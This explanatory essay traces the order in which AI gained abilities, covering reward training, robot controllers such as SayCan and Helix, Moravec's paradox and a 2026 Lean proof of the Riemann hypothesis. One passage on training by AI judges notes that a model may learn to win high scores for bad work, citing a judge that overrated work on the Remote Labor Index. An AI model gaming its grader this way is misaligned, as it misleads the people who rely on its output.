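| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

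Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Many answers were close, including 173 of the 303 counting errors, which were off by one or had a single wrong element. The visual share is high partly because 58% of the questions include a picture. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the exam, classified the errors by cause, but a second model from a different company also did so, and its classification gave 72%.

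The effect of extra reasoning is stronger evidence that the problem is perception. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score in mathematics and procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Thinking for longer helps a model catch an arithmetic mistake, but it doesn't help much if the model has miscounted the mugs.

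Vision questions were easier for people than questions in mathematics and procedures, but for the models the order was clearly reversed. On the candidate questions, people were right 84% of the time in vision and 76% in mathematics and procedures. On single tries at the original questions in the final exam, the 18 models averaged 83% in vision and 98% in mathematics and procedures. The two sets of questions are not the same, so only the order of difficulty can be compared.

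### How reasoning acquired a score

In the 2010s, an engineer who wanted to train a network to reason about any subject would have had trouble saying what the examples and correct answers were. Text prediction supplied both, because the next word in a text is the correct answer for the words before it. Training can use the same loss formula as photograph classification, with possible next words in place of labels such as "mug", "bowl" and "hat".

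Suppose a text reads, "Anna buys three boxes of twelve eggs and breaks five, so she has". The next word is probably "31". A network that has only learned which words often appear together might give "31" a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9. A network that can do the sum might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.1. Other sentences are easier to predict with knowledge of chemistry, grammar or what people do when they are embarrassed. Each of these abilities lowers the loss on some text, so nobody has to write a separate score for it.

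But a model that predicts text well is not always right, because it lowers its loss by repeating mistakes that appear often enough in its training text. Training also requires the model to predict finished proofs, but the text rarely includes the failed attempts that led to them.

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, partly solves this problem. Developers give a model a problem with a checkable answer, and the model writes several attempts. Suppose two out of eight attempts reach the right answer. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, the correct attempts count as 0.75 better than average and the wrong ones as 0.25 worse. Training then makes the words in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work,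 even if nobody has shown it how.

The method depends on earlier training. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Learning to predict text first makes the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

Mathematics and programming suit this method especially well because a program can score the answers. It can compare a final number with the correct one, run code to see whether it works, or check every step of a formal proof, which may be the best automatic score possible. The recent achievements that Kelly and colleagues mention include a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean.

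Other subjects have worse answer keys. In a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. Developers who trained a model on such answers would sometimes penalize correct responses. Checking only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

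Developers can use another AI model to score a legal argument or a building design, but the model in training may learn to get high scores without doing good work. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge rated GPT-5.5's work as acceptable almost three times as often as people did, so a model trained on that judge's scores might only get better at making bad work look acceptable.

### Where the explanation draws the line

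Chess and photograph labelling both have a fixed form and an exact score. The explanation from trainability therefore separates tasks that a program can score from tasks that it can't, and each group includes both perception and thought:

| | Easy to score automatically | Hard to score automatically |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Labelling a photograph, transcribing speech | Noticing whatever matters in a scene |
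| **Thought** | Winning at chess, proving a theorem in Lean | Giving good legal advice |

The availability of data and a score accounts for the order of progress in AI better than a simple division between perception and thought. It explains why machines could label photographs long before they could describe a scene well, why they now prove theorems more reliably than they give good advice, and why reasoning improved so quickly once developers found ways to score it.

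The explanation is less successful at predicting the order in which easily scored tasks were solved, because a score lets engineers measure progress but does not give them a method. In 1971 McCarthy compared programs for four board games, each with fixed rules and a clear winner. The program for kalah, a game of moving counters between pits, was better than any person. A draughts program had drawn some games against the US champion, until he learned how it played. The best chess program played only at the level of a middling club player, and the best Go program could not beat a novice. McCarthy argued that some games were harder because they had more possible moves and required kinds of planning that nobody knew how to program.

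Examples are not always necessary either. Deep Blue relied mainly on rules and search, and AlphaGo could create new examples by playing against itself. A large collection of human examples matters most when nobody can write down the rules or simulate the task.

Counting mugs is harder to explain this way. A program can easily check the answer, and a computer could generate millions of pictures with a known number of mugs. If data and a score were enough, models should have mastered this before research mathematics. One possible reason they didn't is that AI companies put more effort into mathematics and programming. Claude's vision score on Humanity's First Exam rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, so there may be no fundamental obstacle. But the scores do not show whether the improvement came from training on similar tasks or from some other change.

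The biggest gap in the explanation is that trainability accounts for why a network gets better at predicting the next word, but not why that skill brings so many others with it, or why counting objects in a picture was not one of them. Without an answer, it is easy to call a task trainable after a network has succeeded at it, but much harder to predict which ability will come next. Such predictions are harder still for robots because, although a camera can often confirm that a mug has reached the shelf, recorded examples of how to move it there are far scarcer than text.

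## Movement, and the general models that direct robots

Engineers can work around the shortage of recorded movements by building a limited set of motor skills and letting a general reasoning component, called an orchestrator, decide which skill to use and when. This lets the orchestrator choose skills without information about how to bend a wrist, while the skills run without information about the robot's goal. Engineers have designed robots this way since the 1960s. The arrangement closely resembles Fodor's modules under a central system, but the resemblance doesn't show that every intelligent machine must have it.

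### Shakey and STRIPS

In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute in California began building Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera. Other robots of the time needed an instruction for every step, but Shakey could break a task into steps for itself. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described its planner, STRIPS, in 1971. For each action, STRIPS stored what had to be true beforehand and what the action would change. Two simplified entries might look like this:

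| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the box | Robot and box are in the same room | Robot is beside the box | – |
| Push the box through the door | Robot is beside the box, and both are in room 1 | Both are in room 2 | Both are in room 1 |

Suppose the robot and a box are in room 1, and someone wants the box in room 2. STRIPS searches for an action that would put the box there and finds "push the box". The robot must be beside the box to push it, so STRIPS searches for an action that would put it there and finds "go to the box". The plan has two steps, and each one starts a movement routine that engineers wrote in advance.

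STRIPS handles the frame problem in practice by assuming that an action changes only what its entry lists. The method relied on engineers being able to list nearly everything that mattered. They could do this for Shakey's rooms, which had plain walls and a few large blocks, but not for a kitchen.

### Brooks's robots without a planner

In the mid-1980s Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that a robot did not need a central planner. A planner depends on an accurate model of the robot's surroundings, which may change while a program is building the model. Brooks thought a robot could usually look again instead of relying on a model.

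He built his robots in layers. In an early robot, the lowest layer steered it away from anything close, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override a lower one. If the top layer failed, the robot still wandered without hitting anything.

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. When its wheels stopped turning, the arm started to search for a can. The hand closed when something interrupted a light beam between its fingers, so it needed no message from the arm.

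Herbert is good evidence that some useful behaviour needs no central planner. But nobody could ask it to fetch a mug instead, or to leave a can that someone was still drinking from. An engineer had to design new layers for each new job, so a person still did the planning, in advance. Chollet made a similar point when he attributed the intelligence behind a chess program to its makers.

### How SayCan chooses a skill

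Engineers could use language models to interpret almost any request and direct a robot, but a model that receives only text has no information about what the robot can reach. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) presents a solution called SayCan. The robot has already learned a set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model rates how useful each skill would be by calculating how probable its description is as the next step after the request. A separate learned value function estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot multiplies the two numbers and carries out the skill with the highest product.

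Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink," and the sponge is on a counter across the room. With invented numbers, the choice might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Go to the counter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The sponge is more useful but out of reach, so the robot goes to the counter and scores its skills again. The chance of picking up the sponge might now be 0.8, which would raise its product to 0.48. STRIPS would have needed a written rule that the robot must be near a sponge to pick it up, but this robot does things in the right order without one.

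This division lets a team improve the robot just by substituting a better language model, as *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* reports. But a better language model can't fix a clumsy grasp or add a skill that is missing from the list. The parts also share very little information, only two numbers per skill. If there is broken glass in the spill, the language model receives no information about it, and the value function only estimates whether the robot can pick up the sponge.

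### Slow networks and fast networks

By 2025, companies were replacing the list of skills with vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and produce motor commands. The obstacle was that a network large enough to interpret any scene runs too slowly to control a hand.

The robot maker Figure uses both. Figure's *Helix* describes a slow vision-language model that sets the aim and a fast network that moves the upper body of a humanoid robot. The 2026 successor, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, extends the fast network to the legs and adds a third, even faster one for balance. The sizes of the first two networks in this table are those of the original Helix:

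| Network | Job | Weights | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the request, and sets the aim | 7 billion | 7–9 |
| System 1 | Turns the aim and the sensor readings into positions for the joints | 80 million | 200 |
| System 0 | Keeps the body balanced while carrying out the movement | 10 million | 1,000 |

System 2 updates eight times per second, and a dropped cup falls nearly 8 centimetres in the eighth of a second that one update takes. System 1 sends a new command every two-hundredth of a second, in which the cup falls only about a tenth of a millimetre.

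System 2 sends System 1 a list of numbers whose meaning nobody chose, rather than the name of a skill. Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control. When the robot's movement differed from the recorded one, the training procedure corrected System 1 and carried the correction back into System 2, which gradually learned to send whatever helped System 1 move correctly. During training, Figure put a delay between the two networks' inputs to match the delay on a real robot.

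The large network contributes knowledge that the recordings lack. When someone asked a robot to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus. Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of household objects that had not appeared in training, though it gives no success rate.

Google DeepMind also uses a reasoning model and an action model. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, the robot's "high-level brain". This model talks to people, plans tasks that take several minutes, directs the action model and checks whether each step has worked. When asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. The announcement doesn't give the size or update rate of either model.

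### Why walking was easier to train than handling objects

Walking is well suited to training in simulation because a simulator can calculate fairly accurately how stiff legs push against a hard floor, and a program can easily check whether the robot stayed upright and moved as intended. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 simulated robots at once and having it imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. If each simulated robot moved at normal speed, one hour of training would supply almost 23 years of practice.

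A simulation never matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated conditions at random. One simulated robot might be on a slippery floor, while another might have a weak motor. A network that works under all these conditions will usually work on the real robot too. Figure says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Handling objects is much harder to simulate. A sponge squashes, a plastic bag can fold in many ways, and a key may turn or drop depending on exactly where a finger touches it. Engineers therefore rely heavily on recordings of people guiding robots, and each hour of recording takes an hour of someone's work. Some recordings made with one robot can also be used for another. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Apollo robot could perform tasks taught only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot with a different body. By July 2026, according to Parada,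 a smaller version of the action model could adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples.

Google DeepMind's own success rates from that month show how uneven the results were. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them for Apollo with five-fingered hands:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
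| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Sealing a zip-lock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light-bulb tasks use the same hand and bulb. Screwing the bulb in is harder, probably because its thread has to be lined up with the socket. The alignment is hard to see, and people do it largely by feel.

Figure warns against separating walking from handling objects too sharply. Lifting a pan shifts a robot's balance, and each step changes what it can reach. Older robots had one program for walking and another for grasping, so they had to stop and steady themselves before each reach. In Figure's demonstration, a Helix 02 robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The demonstration doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

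### Does a robot hand need touch?

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that current methods will not produce dexterity. He criticised companies for training robots mainly on videos of people using their hands, because a video leaves out the forces that the person feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips fumble badly when lighting a match even though they can see it. Brooks also argued that learning from raw data had succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and prepare such data, which nobody had done for touch.

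A roboticist designed a set of tasks to be too hard for robots without a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both without one, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control.

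This disproves the idea that every delicate task needs touch, but hundreds of demonstrations per task is a lot to collect for a home with thousands of tasks. Figure's engineers also added touch to its newer robot, whose fingertips detect forces as small as three grams. Figure says the fingertips and the cameras in the palms made it possible to do tasks its robots couldn't do before, such as taking a single pill from a box. Since the robot gained both at once, we can't tell from the demonstration how much of the improvement came from touch and how much from a better view.

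*Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes a broader claim about language models that Brooks made in an article by Samuel Greengard: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." He has a point about words, since no description of a knot conveys how tight the rope should feel. But current language models also learn from images, and some now control robots directly. The results from late 2026 are strong evidence that such models contribute something to solving the hard problems.

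### What robots could do in late 2026

The most impressive success rate comes from a narrow task. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, after testing it with Apollo 2 robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and packed them into the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time. A reasoning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

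The trial was a proof of concept. Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot would have an even chance of packing 17 in a row without a mistake. The same parts also arrive in the same place every day, so the task is more like labelling photographs than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

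Results on other tasks improved quickly too, though from a low level. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (智东西, 2026) reports that, from an earlier model to the new one, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A 48% failure rate with the dustpan does not fit the "human-level dexterity" that Google DeepMind advertises on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page.

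Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests a wider range of skills, but in simulation. General-purpose language models control a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practices each task five times and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and details. There are ten tasks, so each model makes 100 scored attempts.

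| Model | Successes out of 100 | Score with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor belt. Every model also reached the goal every time in the walking task. If those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 attempts. The tasks that remain unsolved are ones that most adults do without thinking. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, the models together got only five dishes into the rack.

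The best evidence from a real robot comes from the robotics company XDOF, which tests models on a two-armed machine with 16 handling tasks and 30 attempts at each. The technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot, and it also unfolded a T-shirt, which various models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

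Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks and ranks two general language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. It also tracks five benchmarks over time. The share of their tasks at which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. Playground, which offers to evaluate developers' models, reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks for real robots remain unsolved.

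### Is the division necessary?

General models did not always control robots well on their own. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Anyone who thought intelligence needed separate motor modules could have cited that result as evidence.

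Astra's results weaken the case. In Williams (2026), *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, an OpenAI employee gives the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five rounds it produces a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The data company Toloka compared methods more systematically on a two-armed robot. According to Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting objects when it controlled the movement directly, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Making Astra choose from a list of ready-made movements using their descriptions, as a SayCan robot does, lowered its success rate to 25%, even though that test was easier.

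Researchers who build two-speed models see a similar drawback. *Fast-in-Slow* argues that separating the two networks prevents the fast one from fully using what the slow one has learned, and proposes putting the fast system inside the slow one. Helix partly integrates its two networks by training them together. Its fast network is not strictly a module, because the numbers it receives can carry anything the slow network has learned.

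Speed is a better reason to divide control. Figure's second design added a third level because balance requires corrections a thousand times a second, and a network with billions of weights could not make them that fast. *Robot-Use Agents* lists the delay between commands, caused by slow thinking and slow internet connections, as a current limitation of language models that operate robots. Toropov had to adjust the experiment for the same delay, and each attempt cost about $5. People also have fast local control, which pulls a hand away from a hot pan before they feel the pain.

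Combining the two kinds of system is therefore still sensible. *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Astra shared control with a network trained on robot movements and succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of a handling benchmark. But the work is divided because of delay and cost, which both depend on the computers available. A large network that could run a thousand times a second would remove much of the need for a separate one to keep the robot upright.

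## Moravec's paradox and the record of which abilities came first

In Artificial Analysis' simulated rooms, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at adding numbers on an abacus but never got any laundry into the washing machine. Most adults would find the laundry easier. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

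Moravec's paradox seems to contradict the claim that machines learned to see, hear and move before they could reason. Whether it does depends on which kinds of reasoning and perception Moravec was comparing.

### Moravec's evolutionary argument

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls how the pattern first surprised researchers. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good games of checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

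His explanation goes roughly as follows:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals needed to see and move well to survive.
2. Natural selection therefore had time to organise large parts of the brain very efficiently for seeing and moving.
3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it.
4. So people are extremely good at seeing and moving, but not very good at abstract thought.
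5. Machines reach human level sooner in skills that people are bad at.
6. So machines reach human level in abstract thought before they reach it in seeing and moving.

People overlook how well they see and move because nearly all people and most animals can do both. They overestimate their reasoning because nothing else could match it until computers arrived.

Moravec's best example of poor human performance is the calculation of π. William Shanks spent several years working out 707 digits by hand, a record in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits as a test. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec wrote that people doing longhand arithmetic process only one digit per second, despite using tens of billions of neurons, because those neurons belong to systems for vision and movement. He added that a brain rewired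 into simple arithmetic circuits would outperform early computers a millionfold.

Moravec also tried to measure the gap between computers and people. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. From this he extrapolated that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion calculations per second. He concluded that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in very narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception and movement.

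The third premise is harder to defend than it looks. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that reasoning is effective "only because it is supported by this much older" knowledge of how to see and move. His essay *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, describes formal procedures as a recent addition to social instincts, which in turn rest on perception and movement. But if people need these older abilities to reason well, a computer without them should reason badly.

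Moravec accepted that conclusion for everything outside narrow areas. He complained that AI programs had no common sense. For example, he said, a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. His paradox therefore compares narrow thought, such as draughts, with general perception and movement, whereas the claim that perception came first compares narrow perception, such as face recognition, with general thought. Both claims can be true because the narrow ability came first in each comparison.

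Moravec expected general reasoning to arrive last. He forecast that robots would have the brain power of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, be able to learn in the following decade, and be able to simulate their surroundings in the 2020s. In the 2030s, engineers would combine such a robot with a reasoning program to get most human abilities.

### Erdil's theory of what evolution improved

By 2024, a shortage of computing power could no longer explain why robots were so clumsy. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That is 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's figure, but a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, runs at a speed within that range. Leading AI systems also learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Erdil infers that the brain must have better algorithms (procedures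 for learning and processing information) for the tasks people still do better.

Those procedures must come from evolution, but evolution can't have written the brain's knowledge directly into the genes. Erdil puts the number of connections in the brain at about 100 trillion. Recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil counts as 400 megabytes. This looks low, since each pair is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits. That makes about 750 megabytes. On either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to hold the connection strengths.

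The genome could still specify the general layout of the brain, its way of learning and some basic instincts. Erdil therefore compares evolution to an engineer who designs a neural network and its training procedure, and a person's life to the training. This corrects Moravec's statement that the brain's sensory and motor areas contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", because a baby inherits a very good way of learning to see but has to get the experience for itself.

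On this theory, a skill is hard for machines to match if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions, while mathematical research meets neither. Basic communication meets only the first, because a good communicator gains little when the rest of the species communicates badly, and computers already exchange information much faster than people do.

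Erdil also explains why people find the paradox surprising. They tend to judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers differ from everyone else, and people differ little in abilities that have been under long and intense selection. One person might be ten times more productive than another at mathematical research for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times more efficient. Chess therefore looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling muscles, though Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. The theory implies, as a rule of thumb, that among tasks people have practised for equally long, machines should first master those with the largest gap between typical people and the best.

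A reader of the essay objected that people differ enormously in movement too, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast. Another replied that evolution did not select for gymnastics, and suggested comparing speed on foot. A typical 30-year-old could probably walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take. The same person could not beat a chess champion even with 4.5 times as much thinking time as the champion.

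That is a reasonable defence, but people can also perform alike because a task is easy. Nearly every adult can learn to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, and a very short program can avoid losing too. Erdil's rule would wrongly place the game among the last tasks machines master. But Erdil calls the gap between people only one signal among many, and expects machines to do better wherever they can train on much more data than a person sees.

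### Narayanan's objection to the evidence

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked for evidence behind Moravec's paradox and found that nobody had tested it, as he reports in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Testing it would require measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. Narayanan argues that researchers instead think of tasks that interest their field, which leaves out most tasks that are easy for both people and AI or hard for both.

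Four of his examples are enough to show the effect. In this simplified version, an easy task scores 1 and a hard one scores 2:

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | Interesting to AI researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 1 | 1 | No |
| Playing football | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Searching the web | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Predicting share prices | 2 | 2 | Rarely |

Across all four tasks, the correlation is 0. Of the two tasks that are easy for people, one is easy for AI and one is hard, and the same is true of the two that are hard for people. If researchers leave out share prices and noughts and crosses, only football and web searches remain, and the correlation becomes −1. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the size of that correlation means little. But leaving the same two kinds of task out of a list of thousands would also lower the correlation.

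This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law about all tasks. It doesn't prove the law false, because nobody has measured the full range of tasks and it is unclear what a complete list would contain. The objection is weaker against Moravec's narrower comparison, because robots in the 1970s struggled with blocks while other programs solved calculus problems, however many easy tasks researchers left out.

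Tasks can also move from one group to another, so a list of tasks that are hard for AI is accurate only for the date it was compiled. In August 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was clearly hard for both people and AI. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither had brought a solution any closer that week. Three months later, a mathematician working with AI had proved it.

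Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system can learn without the abilities animals developed earlier. His evidence is that older reasoning programs such as STRIPS worked only in narrow domains with complete rules, and that IBM's Watson did well in demonstrations but failed in real settings. Language models have since weakened this argument, because they learned to prove difficult theorems without learning to walk and while still miscounting mugs. But they learned from text by people who could see and walk, so they may have acquired some of that older knowledge second-hand.

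### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

In the same essay, online by early 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning was "still very much unsolved" in open-ended domains such as law and scientific research, if the aim was to replace human expertise. The clearest evidence against this has since come from mathematics.

The Algorithmic Bridge judged that, at the end of 2025, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. That winter, a Quanta Magazine journalist found that fundamental change was coming but had not yet arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that in July an AI model resolved an algebra problem that had been open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the answer by the next morning. On August 1, Willison (2026) described ten results from OpenAI on problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000, but OpenAI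 did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. That is probably more than all the Lean code people had written before. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

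An expert contributed a good deal to this result. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Quanta's comparison of Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone. Still, McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

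Narayanan could reply that formal mathematics resembles chess, because it has fixed rules and a program can check every step. This proof differs from chess in that nobody could have listed in advance what would matter to it. Torres cites a number theorist who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The search was open-ended, but an exact check at the end seems to have been enough. This fits Narayanan's suggestion that a lack of automatic checks may be what holds back reasoning in fields such as law.

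Experimental research is a harder test because a researcher has to decide what to try and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this on eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Twenty-four experts used the same agent, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

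If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while one by an expert cost $9,123 including salary.

The problems were unusually convenient, because scoring was accurate and typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

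The models' lack of originality is a less convincing reason to discount the result. Of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, none contained a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The experts used known recipes 20% of the time, combined known methods 72% of the time and altered a known method 8% of the time. They had a clearer advantage in recognising when an improvement might be due to luck. The best of them measured how much the results of identical runs varied and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

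*TasteVal* also gave everyone the problem to solve, so it did not test whether models choose worthwhile problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models to judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. *TASTE* scored models against expert opinion, so a model would be marked wrong for preferring a proposal that the experts rejected but that later turned out better. The result still suggests that models in August were much weaker at judging research plans than at carrying them out.

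People also still set the agenda for mathematical research and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. The purpose of mathematics depends partly on what people want, so people might keep choosing the direction of research even if machines became good at choosing it.

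By December 2026, "very much unsolved" was therefore too strong for scientific research as a whole. It was still fair for choosing problems and for work that nobody can check quickly. None of these results concern law. Narayanan had partly updated his view by July. In his keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

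### When machines reached skilled human level

The dates below are approximate, because "skilled" means something different in each field.

| Ability | Date | Evidence | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1950s | Erdil, on multiplying ten-digit numbers | A person still had to set up the calculation |
| Draughts | By 1965 | Moravec, on "good games" | A later program drew with the US champion only until he learned how it played |
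| Chess | By 1991 | Moravec, on two machines of grandmaster level | People typed in the moves, and no machine beat the world champion in a match until 1997 |
| Image labelling | 2015 | Microsoft's ImageNet result | The human score came from one person, using a fixed list of 1,000 labels |
| Speech transcription | About 2016 | A Microsoft system that matched professional transcribers | The test used recorded telephone calls, not noisy rooms |
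| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol | AlphaGo could play only Go |
| Competition mathematics | Mid-2025 | Fortune, on five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The contestants are school students, and each problem has a known solution |
| Research mathematics | 2026 | Lean and Mathlib communities, on the Riemann hypothesis | An expert guided the work for months |
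| Household handling | Not by December 2026 | Artificial Analysis' simulation and Playground's robot benchmarks | Robots already do some individual tasks well |

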